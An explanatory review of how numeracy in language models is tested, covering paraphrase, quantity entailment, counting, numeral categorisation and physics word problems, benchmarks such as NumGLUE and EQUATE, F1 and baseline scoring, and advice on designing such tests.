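# Evaluating numeracy in language models: the main kinds of test and what their scores show

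## What numeracy is and what the five kinds of test ask

Numeracy, in research on language models, is the ability to understand, compare and use numbers as they occur in text. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that text contains many numbers. English Wikipedia alone has more than 150 million across 6 million pages, according to *Representing Numbers in NLP* (Thawani, Pujara and colleagues, 2021). For a long time researchers either filtered numbers out before training or handled them like any other word. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) was an early argument for handling them better. It discussed numeracy alongside literacy and noted that work on language models did not explicitly measure numeracy. Many tests have followed, but they measure rather different abilities under the name "numeracy",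 which is why Thawani and colleagues complained of confusion.

A numeral is the written form of a number, so "16", "sixteen" and "1.6 × 10" are different numerals for the same value. A quantity is a value with its unit or the thing counted, such as 40 mm or three birds. Two quantities can be equal even if their numerals differ, as with 40 mm and 4 cm.

Some models make mistakes when working out the value of a numeral. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first, got 94% right. Seven smaller open models got between 50% and 70%, where guessing gets 50%. Models made no errors when both numerals were in the same notation.

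Numeracy also differs from mathematics. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, distinguishes the two roughly as one would distinguish literacy from literature. Mathematics involves abstract reasoning and proof, while numeracy involves reading, comparing and handling numbers. A model can therefore produce an advanced proof and still misread a decimal, and the usual example is the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. In Ni's tests, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 96.8% of a set of school word problems. On bare number tasks (comparing, converting, adding), it scored 76.6% with numerals of ordinary length and 40.2% with longer ones.

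Training for mathematics does not reliably close the gap either. Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, tested 49 open models, including two related 7-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek. The one with mathematical training did better on arithmetic (56.7% against 48.1%) but worse on sentences with "more than" and "less than" (38.1% against 47.2%).

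### Tokens and scores

Part of the trouble models have with numbers comes from how they read text. They read it in tokens, pieces that they treat as single units, and a long numeral may take up several. *Improving Numeracy by Input Reframing and Quantitative Pre-Finetuning Task* (Chen, Takamura and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 147702 in two older models. BERT receives it as 147, 70 and 2, while RoBERTa receives 147 and 702. RoBERTa's split happens to fall at the thousands, but BERT's produces a "70" that stands for seven hundred, and nothing in the token marks this.

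Ni explains the 9.11 error the same way. If the model receives 9.11 as the pieces 9, point, 11 and 9.9 as 9, point, 9, it may compare 11 with 9. That is plausible, but the models in Yuchi and colleagues' experiment also split numerals and had no trouble within one notation, so splitting is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Scores need to be handled as carefully as tokens. Suppose a test has ten items, of which six are correctly labelled "true", three "false" and one "undecided". A model gets five of the "true" items right and calls the sixth "false". It gets two of the "false" items right and calls the third "false" item and the "undecided" item "true". Its accuracy, the share of items it gets right, is 7 out of 10.

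Precision and recall look at one label at a time. The model said "true" seven times and was right five times, so its precision on "true" is 5/7. It found five of the six items that really were true, so its recall is 5/6. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives F1 scores of 0.77 for "true", 0.67 for "false" and 0 for "undecided". Macro F1 is the average of those three, 0.48, so every class counts equally, however rare it is. Micro F1 pools all the items before computing the score, so every item counts equally. When each item has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, which is 0.70 here.

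A model that always answers "true" scores 60% but has a macro F1 of only 0.25. That 60% is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, and it makes the first model's 70% much less impressive.

Some models score no better than they would by always giving the same answer. In Mahendra and colleagues' arithmetic set, 2,480 of 5,869 sentence pairs are labelled "true", so always answering "true" would score 42.3%. Llemma-7B, an open model with mathematical training, scored 42.0%. In 2019, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues reported in *EQUATE* that nine published models did no better on average than the majority baseline on sentences with quantities.

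### One fact in five tests

The example "Joan had 70 shells and gave away 43" is a variation on an item from *NUMGLUE* (Mishra, Mitra and colleagues, 2022).

In a paraphrase test, the tester pairs "Joan had 70 shells and gave away 43" with "Joan had seventy shells and gave away forty-three" and asks whether the two sentences agree, expecting a yes. Mahendra and colleagues built similar pairs, such as "16 shirts" with "sixteen shirts" and 40 mm with 4 cm. Another version keeps the numerals and changes the form of the problem, so that "How many shells does Joan have left?" and "Joan has ___ shells left" should both produce 27. The tester scores whether each answer is correct as well as how often the answers agree, because a model that answers 43 both times is consistent but wrong.

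In quantity entailment, the fact becomes the premise, and the model judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undecided given that premise. "Joan has fewer than 30 shells left" is true. "Joan has 43 shells left" is false, but a model may accept it because 43 appears in the premise. "Joan gave 20 shells to Sam" is undecided. The score is accuracy or F1 over the three labels, and macro F1 is the safer choice if "undecided" is rare.

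To test counting, the example needs more detail. Joan had 70 shells and gave away 43, of which 20 went to Sam, 15 to Tim and 8 to Ann. How many people got shells? The only accepted answer is 3. None of the five numbers in the text is 3, so a model can't answer correctly by copying one. DROP, a large reading-comprehension dataset from 2019, contains questions like this about sports reports, such as how many goals a team scored.

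In numeral categorisation, the model labels what a numeral represents and does no calculation. The tester marks the "43" and supplies labels such as price, date, age and quantity, and the model should answer "quantity". In "Joan, 43, had 70 shells", the right label for "43" would be "age". These tests typically use financial tweets. Some labels are far more common than others, so testers should report both micro and macro F1.

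A physics word problem adds a physical law and units. For example, if each of Joan's shells has a mass of 10 g and gravity is 10 m/s², what is the weight of the shells she has left? The model has to subtract to find the number of shells (27), multiply to find their mass (270 g), convert that to kilograms (0.27 kg) and apply weight = mass × gravity to get 2.7 newtons. Answers are usually scored by exact match on the final value, so a correct subtraction followed by a wrong conversion gets no credit, and the score doesn't show which step failed.

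| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Typical dataset | Usual metric | A pass suggests | A pass does not suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Treat two forms of one number or problem alike | Mahendra and colleagues' normalisation pairs | Accuracy or F1, plus agreement between versions | The model links different notations to one value | Correct calculation with that value |
| Quantity entailment | Label a hypothesis true, false or undecided | EQUATE | Accuracy, micro or macro F1 | It can check a claim against a text with numbers | Skill with numbers, if wording gives the label away |
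| Counting | Give the number of things the text mentions | Counting questions in DROP | Exact match | It can keep track of separate items | The same skill on much longer lists |
| Numeral categorisation | Name the role of a marked numeral | Financial tweets | Micro and macro F1 | It uses context to interpret a numeral | Any grasp of the numeral's size |
| Physics and chemistry word problems | Calculate an answer using a scientific rule | Task 2 of NumGLUE | Exact match or F1 | It can pick a rule and carry it through | Robustness to new numbers or wording |

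### Exact or approximate, abstract or grounded

Thawani and colleagues proposed sorting numeracy tests by granularity and by units. Granularity is whether a number must be exact, as in "birds have two legs", or can be approximate, as in "Jon is about 180 cm tall". Units distinguish abstract tasks, which use numbers alone (2 + 3 = 5), from grounded tasks, which attach numbers to things (2 apples + 3 apples = 5 apples). They prefer to keep abstract and grounded tasks separate because abstract items are easy to generate by the thousand, while grounded ones require understanding the words around the number.

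Word problems are exact and grounded. Numeral categorisation is also grounded, but Thawani and colleagues class it as approximate, because changing Joan's 43 shells to 44 does not change the label. They leave counting outside their main scheme, but it is exact and can be either abstract (how many numbers are in this list?) or grounded (how many people got shells?). They do not classify quantity entailment, which is grounded and can be exact or approximate, since checking "27 left" requires the exact figure and checking "fewer than 30" requires only a rough one.

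Of the five kinds of test, paraphrase fits this classification worst. Thawani and colleagues classify recognizing that "2" equals 2.0 as approximate and abstract, largely because researchers at the time measured it by estimating a value from the model's internal state. But recognizing that 40 mm equals 4 cm is surely exact and grounded.

Most of the five kinds therefore test exact, grounded numeracy. Anyone who relies on them alone learns little about estimation (how much does a dog weigh?) or about comparing bare numerals, where Yuchi and colleagues found their errors. *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) offers a different scheme, with four levels from representation through number sense and manipulation to complex reasoning. That scheme is more useful for finding where a model fails, but less useful for finding what a set of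 tests leaves out.

### Suites that combine several kinds

No single kind of test covers numeracy, so researchers have combined several. NumGLUE gathers about 100,000 questions in eight tasks, four new and four from existing datasets, but none of the tasks covers numeral categorisation. Mishra and colleagues split each task at random into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, keeping all questions about the same passage in the same part. Their overall score is the unweighted average of the eight F1 scores.

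| NumGLUE task | Questions | Best overall model, 2022 (F1) | Humans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyday knowledge plus arithmetic | 404 | 7.4 | 94.4 |
| 2. Physics and chemistry plus arithmetic | 1,620 | 38.8 | 94.5 |
| 3. Comparison of quantities | 807 | 58.0 | 97.8 |
| 4. Fill in the blank | 1,100 | 36.8 | 95.0 |
| 5. Reading comprehension, numeric answer | 54,212 | 69.2 | 94.7 |
| 6. Reading comprehension, other answer | 32,724 | 70.8 | 96.1 |
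| 7. Quantity entailment | 9,702 | 85.8 | 96.5 |
| 8. Arithmetic word problems | 1,266 | 23.6 | 92.8 |
| Unweighted average | | 48.8 | 95.2 |

The majority baseline was 14.3. The overall score gives each task equal weight. If tasks counted in proportion to their size, the best model would have scored about 70 instead of 48.8, because the two big reading tasks make up 85% of the questions. Equal weighting also means that each of Task 1's roughly 81 test questions moves the overall score by about 0.15 points. The human score is based on only four annotators and at most 100 questions per task.

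Later work has mostly used NumGLUE as one part of a mixture of mathematics tests. *MAmmoTH* (2023) reports 74.4% accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra mathematical training. That result is "in-domain", meaning that the training data covered the same kind of material. It is also an accuracy, whereas the 48.8 reported by Mishra and colleagues is a mean F1, so comparing the two shows progress but not how much. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, included NumGLUE among eight benchmarks and reported gains relative to an untrained starting point. Neither paper updates the 2022 average, and the old 46-point gap to humans is no guide to current models.

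Quantitative 101, which Chen, Takamura and colleagues assembled in 2023, is narrower. It combines quantity entailment from EQUATE, the comparison questions from NumGLUE's Task 3, and a task of predicting the order of magnitude of a hidden number in market comments and headlines. The total score is the average of eight results, using macro F1 for the magnitude task and micro F1 for the others. Totals in 2023 ranged from about 64 to 72. One of the eight results was close to 100 for every model; without it, BERT's total falls from 67.2 to 62.5. On the two-option comparison questions, BERT scored 53.2, only slightly above the 50 expected from guessing.

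A year later the suite became part of a shared competition, described in *SemEval-2024 Task 7* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Of the 124 teams that registered, 20 submitted papers. The organisers now used micro F1 throughout, so the totals are not exactly comparable with those of 2023. One team entered Flan-T5, a Google model, and scored 70.1. Another fine-tuned Microsoft's Orca 2, had it write out its reasoning, and reported more than 96% on every subtask. The organisers concluded from results like these that the traditional tasks were "nearly resolved".

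That conclusion seems a little hasty. The other three teams with a score on the comparison questions got between 53.7 and 61.1, so far below the leading score that it should be checked for leaked test items before anyone relies on it. Models also still made errors on a related task, filling in the missing number in a headline. One article described a couple with three children who took in a dying friend's six children. The original headline began "Mother of 3", but three of the four best systems filled in 6 and the other filled in 7.

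Newer suites separate current models better, but their rankings differ. NumericBench, from *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025), places numbers in lists, stock tables and weather records. When Ni ran it in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on questions about lists of 100 numbers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%. On the bare number tasks with numerals of ordinary length, Claude scored higher, 82.2% to 76.6%.

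## Paraphrase: recognising the same number or problem in another form

A paraphrase test can change the notation of a number or the wording of a problem. Notation tests and rewording tests need separate scores, because a model can pass a notation test without doing any arithmetic.

### One value in different notations

Mahendra and colleagues built a notation test with 986 sentence pairs about numerals and 1,292 about units. They took the sentences from school word problems and Wiki-Convert, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. For the numeral pairs, they used a dictionary that matches digits to words, so a true pair might have "16 shirts" in the premise and "sixteen shirts" in the hypothesis. The dictionary covers numbers under 100 and round hundreds and thousands, such as 200 and 3,000. They left out numbers like 234 because people rarely write them in words.

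They made false pairs in two ways. Sometimes they picked a different number at random and wrote it in words. Sometimes they added or removed part of the number's name, so that a premise with 22 might come with a hypothesis that has "twenty". (The example they print for this method sets 22 against "twenty two", which is a true pair. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but anyone who reuses the data should check a sample of the labels.)

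Mahendra and colleagues built the unit pairs from a conversion table for lengths, weights and areas. True pairs either write the same unit differently ("square kilometre" as km²) or convert the whole quantity (40 mm to 4 cm). False pairs change the number, the unit or both, as when 285 kilograms becomes 285 grams. All the conversions are metric, which also avoids rounding problems such as treating 5 miles (8.04672 km) as 8 km. Because equivalence is symmetric, they also swapped premises and hypotheses to get more pairs, so there are probably fewer independent items than the totals suggest.

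About half the pairs are true and the rest are false, so "Maybe" is always wrong, although the prompt offers it as an answer alongside "True" and "False". Google's Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 0.885 on the numerals but a macro F1 of 0.938. If it had answered "Maybe" on 11.5% of the pairs and got the rest right, its F1 would be 0.939. So nearly all its errors were "Maybe" answers, and it almost never mistook one number for another.

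| Model | Kind of model | Numerals (macro F1) | Units (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Small, trained on sentence pairs | 0.978 | 0.892 |
| ALBERT | Small, trained on sentence pairs | 0.965 | 0.905 |
| InternLM2-7B | General | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | Mathematical | 0.737 | 0.657 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | General | 0.927 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base version | Mathematical | 0.553 | 0.573 |
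| Qwen2-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | Mathematical | 0.992 | 0.834 |

In Mahendra and colleagues' main results, 15 of the 20 models had an F1 above 0.9 on the numerals, but only ALBERT did on the units. Four of the seven mathematical models scored below 0.8 on the numerals, while none of the seven general models did.

Some of the weaker mathematical models may have struggled with the true-or-false format rather than being harmed by their mathematical training. Qwen2-Math's F1 on numerals rose from 0.553 to 0.992 with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. That training probably taught the model how to answer a true-or-false question, since it is unlikely to have taught it what "seventy-six" means.

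Mahendra and colleagues also checked whether models could use number words in other tasks. They rewrote 500 arithmetic items in six versions, with digits, words or a mixture, and 750 comparison items in three versions. Scores varied a little, but the researchers found no significant difference between digits and words.

The hardest decision in such a test is what counts as a different number. If Charles travelled for three hours, some people would say it is false that he travelled for 2 hours because the times differ, while others would say it is true because a three-hour journey includes two hours of travelling. Mahendra and colleagues labelled such pairs false. This choice could affect many items, because premises and hypotheses were swapped, so roughly half of the false numeral pairs should have the smaller number in the hypothesis. Wording such as "a total of 16 shirts" helps because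 it rules out the "at least 16" reading.

The limit to small and round numbers also makes the test easier. Pal and Baral (2021), in *Investigating Numeracy Learning Ability of a Text-to-Text Transfer Model*, trained three sizes of T5, an early Google model, to turn number words into digits, using only numbers below 10,000. With 4,900 training examples and answers written one digit at a time, the largest T5 correctly converted 100% of new numbers below 10,000, but only 10% of those between 10,000 and a million. The smallest did best on the larger numbers, with 39%. One model turned "eight hundred fifty five thousand five hundred fifty seven" into 8557, which has four digits, like most of the numbers it had trained on.

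Those scores don't show how well current models do, since these were trained on far more numbers, but they are a good reason to include some long, irregular numerals in a notation test. Writing numbers as words doesn't remove the difficulty. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with others. Most of these models did slightly better with "twenty-four" than with "24", but accuracy was low with both.

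### Using a number in an unfamiliar notation

A model may correctly match two forms of a number and still fail to use one of them. This happened when Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary digits. Their dataset has 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from two to nine digits, 11,200 in all, of which they kept 1,600 for testing. Each prompt contained one solved example followed by the question.

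The scores of around 50% in this experiment reflect a bias towards one position, not partial skill. Llama-2-7B ignored the numbers and chose whichever position had held the right answer in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, its choice switched too. Some of the other small models did this to a lesser extent, and GPT-4.1 hardly did it.

Every model did better with more examples, up to about five. Pairs of numbers within about 7% of each other remained hard, with the small models near chance and GPT-4.1 right between 75% and 85% of the time. Accuracy also tended to fall as the numbers got longer. But Yuchi and colleagues could recover the right answer from the small models' internal states more than 90% of the time, so the models' difficulty seems to be in giving the answer.

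They acknowledge that all the exponents in their test are positive, although negative ones such as 10⁻³ are common in science, and that every question uses the same prompt.

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found a similar gap between recognising numerals and using them. They wrote 336 calculations in 20 scripts besides the usual digits, including Devanagari, Thai and Tamil. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, correctly converted 92% of the numerals they tried into ordinary digits, and GPT-4o converted 89%. But when the calculations were in the other scripts, the accuracy of the four large models fell by roughly 66% to 87% on average. Naming the script in the prompt didn't help. A list showing which digit corresponds to which helped most.

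Separators caused smaller problems. Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits but wrote numbers in six regional styles, such as 922,436.38 (usual in the United States) and 922.436,38 (usual in much of Europe). When they accepted answers in any style, most models did nearly as well as with plain numbers, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly. When answers had to match the question's style, the European style was the hardest. Two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%, while a description of the separators made almost no difference.

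Some of these items are ambiguous for people as well. In "922.436,38 + 4.359", the second number means 4,359, but an English reader who saw it alone would take it for a little more than four. The reader can tell only from the first number that the period separates thousands.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, tended to do better at comparing quantities when the unit was written "centimeter" rather than "cm", although not in every setting. Removing trailing zeros (5.100 to 5.1) changed 1.7% of its decisions, whereas swapping the order of the two quantities changed 6.1%. A tester who compares two notations should therefore keep the order of the quantities fixed, or run both orders.

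### One problem in different wordings

Mishra and colleagues illustrate rewording with a simple problem in which John had 5 apples and gave 3 to Peter. They ask how many apples John has now, pose the same question as a blank to fill in ("John has ___ apples now"), ask whether "John has 2 apples now" follows, and ask who has more apples. GPT-3-Instruct, an OpenAI model, gave inconsistent answers even after an expert had adjusted its settings. This is only an illustration, since it covers one problem and an old model.

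Some of the four versions are better paraphrases than others. The answer to both the question and the blank is 2. The answer to "Who has more apples?" is "Peter", which takes an extra step to work out because the text doesn't give Peter's starting number. He must have at least 3 apples now, which is more than John's 2. A model could subtract correctly and still get this version wrong without being inconsistent.

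Mishra and colleagues made NumGLUE's 1,100 fill-in-the-blank items (Task 4) from existing word problems. Many are simple rewordings, but others are new problems. In one original, Tom has 74 dollars, washes cars and ends up with 86, and the question is how much he earned (12). In the fill-in-the-blank version, he starts with 74 dollars and earns another 86, and the question is how much he has now (160). The numbers are the same but the calculation is different, so a tester can't treat the items as paraphrases of their originals without checking each one.

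NumGLUE also can't show whether a model is consistent from one format to another. To keep the suite varied, Mishra and colleagues removed word problems from Task 8 that closely resembled the blanks in Task 4, so the two tasks don't contain matched pairs. GPT-3 scored 40 on both when its prompt had examples from the same task. Even with matched problems, the share it got right in both formats could have been anything from 0 to 40%. When the prompt mixed examples from all eight tasks, GPT-3 scored 1 on the blanks and 4 on the word problems, so it seems to have relied heavily on seeing examples in the right format.

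Measuring consistency requires several versions of the same question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made about eight rewordings of each of 989 school word problems from GSM8K and 152 competition problems from MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". The researchers kept a rewording only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini confirmed that the meaning was unchanged, and a separate model found that the original and the rewording implied each other. They turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

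Average scores changed only a little. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and averaged 89.7% across all versions. Its most common result across the versions, right or wrong, differed from its original result on 3.1% of problems. This happened with 1.9% of the problems it had first solved and 22.4% of those it had first got wrong.

The share of problems a model gets right in every version is a stricter measure. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues report this share as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. The higher figure can't be correct, because it conflicts with the model's reported average of 89.7%. GPT-4.1 got most versions right for 93.6% of the problems. If it had got every version right for 87.2%, it would have got at least half the versions right for another 6.4%, and its average would be at least 87.2 + 3.2 = 90.4%. The lower figure is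 possible, and would mean that GPT-4.1 failed at least one version of about a quarter of the problems it had first got right.

Some of that may be due to faulty rewordings. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of a sample of GSM8K pairs, so about one rewording in thirteen may have changed the problem. If those were spread at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty version out of eight. Average accuracy also fell by similar amounts for weak and strong models (4.4 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 5.4 for the largest), as would happen if faulty questions caused the drop. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with two models as judges, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%, and again found small average changes with larger changes on individual problems. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

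Extended reasoning made models more consistent. For the largest Qwen3 model, the share of problems whose most common result differed from the original fell from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500. Rewording also seems to affect factual questions more than maths problems. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share for GPT-4.1 was 13.9%, although this is higher partly because a refusal to answer counts as a separate result.

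### Building a small paraphrase test

A useful test can be quite small, starting with 100 problems and three further versions of each: one in different notation, one in different wording, and one near miss in which a number or unit has changed. Without the near misses, a model that always answers "same" would get full marks. Some of them should be close, such as 1,234 against 1.241 × 10³, and they should include long numbers and negative exponents.

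Test designers should have two people answer every version without seeing the others, and drop any version where their answers don't fit the original. This is slower than asking a model to check, but the GSM8K rewordings show why it is worth the time. Designers should also vary the order of the options and the example in the prompt, so that a model can't score well by always picking the same position.

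Scoring should accept the right value in any notation unless the test is of notation itself. Reddy and colleagues usefully recorded right values in the wrong format separately. The results should include the accuracy for each version, the share of problems the model gets right in every version, and the share where its answer changes. A 3% change rate on 100 problems is only three problems, so comparing two strong models takes several hundred problems.

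Most of the mistakes in writing pairs come from changes that look harmless:

| Original | Rewritten | Right label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 4 cm | Same | Exact conversion |
| 5 miles | 8 km | Different | Rounding has removed about 47 m |
| about 40 people | 40 people | Different | The rewritten version is more exact |
| about 40 people | 41 people | Undecided | 41 fits "about 40", but so do other numbers |
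| at least 3 hours | 3 hours | Different | Five hours would fit only the original |
| at least 3 birds | more than 2 birds | Same | Birds come in whole numbers |
| at least 3 hours | more than 2 hours | Different | Two and a half hours fits only the rewritten version |

Test writers should decide before writing items whether to forbid rounding or allow a tolerance, such as 1%. If they allow one, they should state it in the prompt so that the model has the same rule as the scorer. The simplest way to handle sentences with "about" or "at least" is to leave them out, as Mahendra and colleagues did. Test writers who include them should keep them in a separate group and label them by hand, since swapping numerals automatically will often produce the wrong label.

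## Quantity entailment: deciding what a sentence with numbers implies

Quantity entailment tests focus on phrases such as "at least" and "less than", which complicate paraphrase tests. Research papers usually call the three labels entailment (true), contradiction (false) and neutral (undecided).

The labels are easiest to define with ranges. "Less than 80 m" allows every distance under 80 m, while "20 m" allows only one. The hypothesis is true if it allows every value that the premise allows, false if it allows none of them, and undecided if it allows some but not others. Mahendra and colleagues give a pair for each label:

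| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasik walked 20 m | Rasik walked less than 80 m | True | 20 is below 80 |
| Rasik walked not more than 20 m | Rasik walked 40 m | False | The premise rules out anything above 20 |
| Rasik walked less than 80 m | Rasik walked less than 20 m | Undecided | 10 m fits both sentences, 50 m fits only the premise |

Sentences that require arithmetic are judged the same way. If Sam had 9 dimes and his dad gave him 7, "Sam has 16 dimes now" is true and "Sam has 7 dimes now" is false. If the premise says his dad gave him "more dimes" instead of 7, "Sam has 16 dimes now" is undecided because the reader can't calculate the sum.

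Real text is often less direct. In one news pair, a candidate has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he failed to reach 50%. That is true because, if precincts are of similar size, winning every remaining vote would bring him to only about 48.2%.

The label "false" also depends on two assumptions. When the premise says that a crash killed 79 people and the hypothesis says that it killed 80, the hypothesis is false only if both sentences describe the same crash and "79" means exactly 79. A reader who takes "79" to mean "at least 79", as some people would with Charles's three-hour journey, should answer "undecided".

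### The five sets in EQUATE

Ravichander and colleagues put together EQUATE from three sets of sentences that people wrote for other purposes and two synthetic sets.

| Set | Pairs | Labels | Source | Who or what assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 2 | Earlier entailment competitions | Experts |
| NewsNLI | 968 | 2 | CNN articles and their summaries | Crowdworkers, with expert checks |
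| RedditNLI | 250 | 3 | Headlines on Reddit's economics forum | Two experts |
| Stress Test | 7,500 | 3 | Algebra word problems | A program |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 2 | Arithmetic word problems | A program |

RTE-Quant began as another researcher's collection of quantity pairs from the second to fourth rounds of a competition on entailment. Ravichander and colleagues removed the pairs that depended on reasoning about time, which they thought needed specialised knowledge, and this left only 166 pairs. At an accuracy of about 60%, the margin of error on a set that size is roughly 7 points either way, so small differences between models are unreliable.

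To build NewsNLI, researchers picked summary points that contained quantities and paired each with the two most similar sentences in the article. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. The researchers then chose 1,000 pairs with few shared words and similar sentence lengths, which makes it harder to score well by matching words. They also dropped pairs that turned out not to involve quantities.

Experts labelled 100 of the NewsNLI pairs as a check. The crowd's combined label matched theirs for 85% of the pairs, while a single worker's label matched 75.8% of the time. The experts settled the disagreements, but if they did so only for the pairs they saw, perhaps one in seven of the remaining labels would differ from an expert's. A model that always agreed with the experts could then score about 85%, and if two models both score higher than that, the difference between them may only reflect how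 well each reproduces the crowd's mistakes.

For RedditNLI, the researchers collected headlines with quantities, grouped similar ones that appeared within three days of each other, and took the 300 closest pairs. They discarded nonsensical titles, such as strings of stock prices. Two experts labelled the remaining 250 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

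Only RedditNLI and the Stress Test have a separate "undecided" label. The labels in the other three sets only show whether the hypothesis follows, yes or no, and the meaning of "no" varies among them. It usually means "undecided" in NewsNLI, since summaries rarely contradict their articles, but it always means "false" in AwpNLI.

In AwpNLI, a program turns word problems into entailment pairs. In one problem, Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, and the question is how many dollars he had left. The program uses the statements as the premise. It finds the person, the verb and the unit in the question and makes the template "Gary has ___ dollars left". Filling in 18 gives the true hypothesis. For the false one, the program picks a random wrong number from an interval of 10 around the right answer, or of 5 if the answer is below 5. The result might be "Gary has 21 dollars left". About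 2% of the hypotheses were ungrammatical, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

The narrow interval is a good choice because a model can reject "Gary has 9,000 dollars left" without subtracting, but to reject 21 dollars it has to do the subtraction or something close to it.

The Stress Test also takes its premises from word problems, but it requires no such calculation because the hypothesis changes only one number and adds a phrase such as "less than". For example, "a company employs 100 men to build a highway" entails that it employs less than 700 men. Mahendra and colleagues later left this set out of their own benchmark, partly because its "undecided" pairs are all true pairs with the two sentences swapped.

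### The 2019 results and a rule-based rival

Ravichander and colleagues tested nine published models that had learned entailment from MultiNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because even BERT and GPT, the first OpenAI model of that name, were very small by current standards.

| Set | Majority baseline | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
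| RTE-Quant | 57.8 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| NewsNLI | 50.7 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| RedditNLI | 58.4 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Stress Test | 33.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 71.5 |
| Average gain over the baseline | | +5.8 | +1.7 | +10.6 |

Four of the nine models beat the majority baseline on average across the five sets, and the mean score of all nine was 0.7 points below it. No model beat the baseline on RedditNLI. Most scored almost exactly 50% on AwpNLI, which requires calculation.

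Q-REAS is a program of hand-written rules that Ravichander and colleagues built as a comparison. It beat every neural model on the two synthetic sets, but it was 8.1 points behind GPT on average on the three natural ones. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract the quantities.** Q-REAS finds the noun phrases that contain numbers and records the value and unit of each, along with details such as the verb. It stores values as ranges, so "fewer than 10 apples" covers everything up to 10, and "about 100" covers 98 to 102.
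2. **Match the units.** It compares only quantities of the same kind. If the premise mentions four Iraqi policemen and the hypothesis mentions 7 US soldiers, it discards that pairing. Two units match if they are the same word, if a dictionary database links them as synonyms or as a kind and its broader class, or if one is a job or nationality and the other means "person".
3. **Compose equations.** It looks for a calculation that turns the premise's quantities into the hypothesis's. From "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother" it can produce 3 − 1 = 2, which justifies "I have two apples". The number of possible equations grows very fast, so the program requires the units to fit and considers at most 50 candidates for each quantity.
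4. **Decide.** It answers "true" only if it has justified every quantity in the hypothesis. It answers "false" if it has marked any of them as contradicted, and "undecided" otherwise.

Most of Q-REAS's weaknesses follow from these steps. If two people were injured in an attack, it doesn't follow that two people carried it out, but the numbers and units match. Birds and nests are different units, so the program can't use "3 birds and 6 nests" to justify "3 more nests than birds". One NewsNLI premise names two suspects aged 16 and 17, and its hypothesis mentions "two teen suspects". A reader has to recognise the numbers as ages, know that people of those ages are teenagers, and count them.

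Even when a program correctly justifies every quantity in the hypothesis, the premise may not entail the hypothesis. For example, "Sam believed Joan had 5 apples" justifies the quantity in "Joan had 5 apples" but doesn't entail that Joan had them, because Sam may be wrong.

### Changing one number

A model may score well on NewsNLI by relying on the wording and not the numbers. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues took the true pairs in which the same quantity appears in both sentences and changed the quantity in the hypothesis. For example, they changed a crash that "took the lives of 79 people" to one that took the lives of 80, which made the right answer "false".

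GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the original pairs to 51.2% on the changed ones, while that of Q-REAS rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. (The researchers report 218 changed pairs, but none of these percentages is possible with 218. All four fit 211.)

They concluded that GPT relied on verbal cues instead of reasoning about the numbers. That seems mostly right, though GPT did not ignore the numbers entirely. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a pair, and only one of those answers could be right, so its two scores would add up to at most 100. GPT's add up to 123, so it must have got both versions right for at least 23% of the pairs. About 43% of its errors on the changed pairs were "undecided", which suggests that the new number had some effect there too.

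The same calculation gives at least 73% for Q-REAS. Its 98.1% alone would be less impressive, because every changed pair is false and a program that rejects anything unusual would also score well. Reports of changed-number tests should therefore include the share of pairs the model gets right in both versions.

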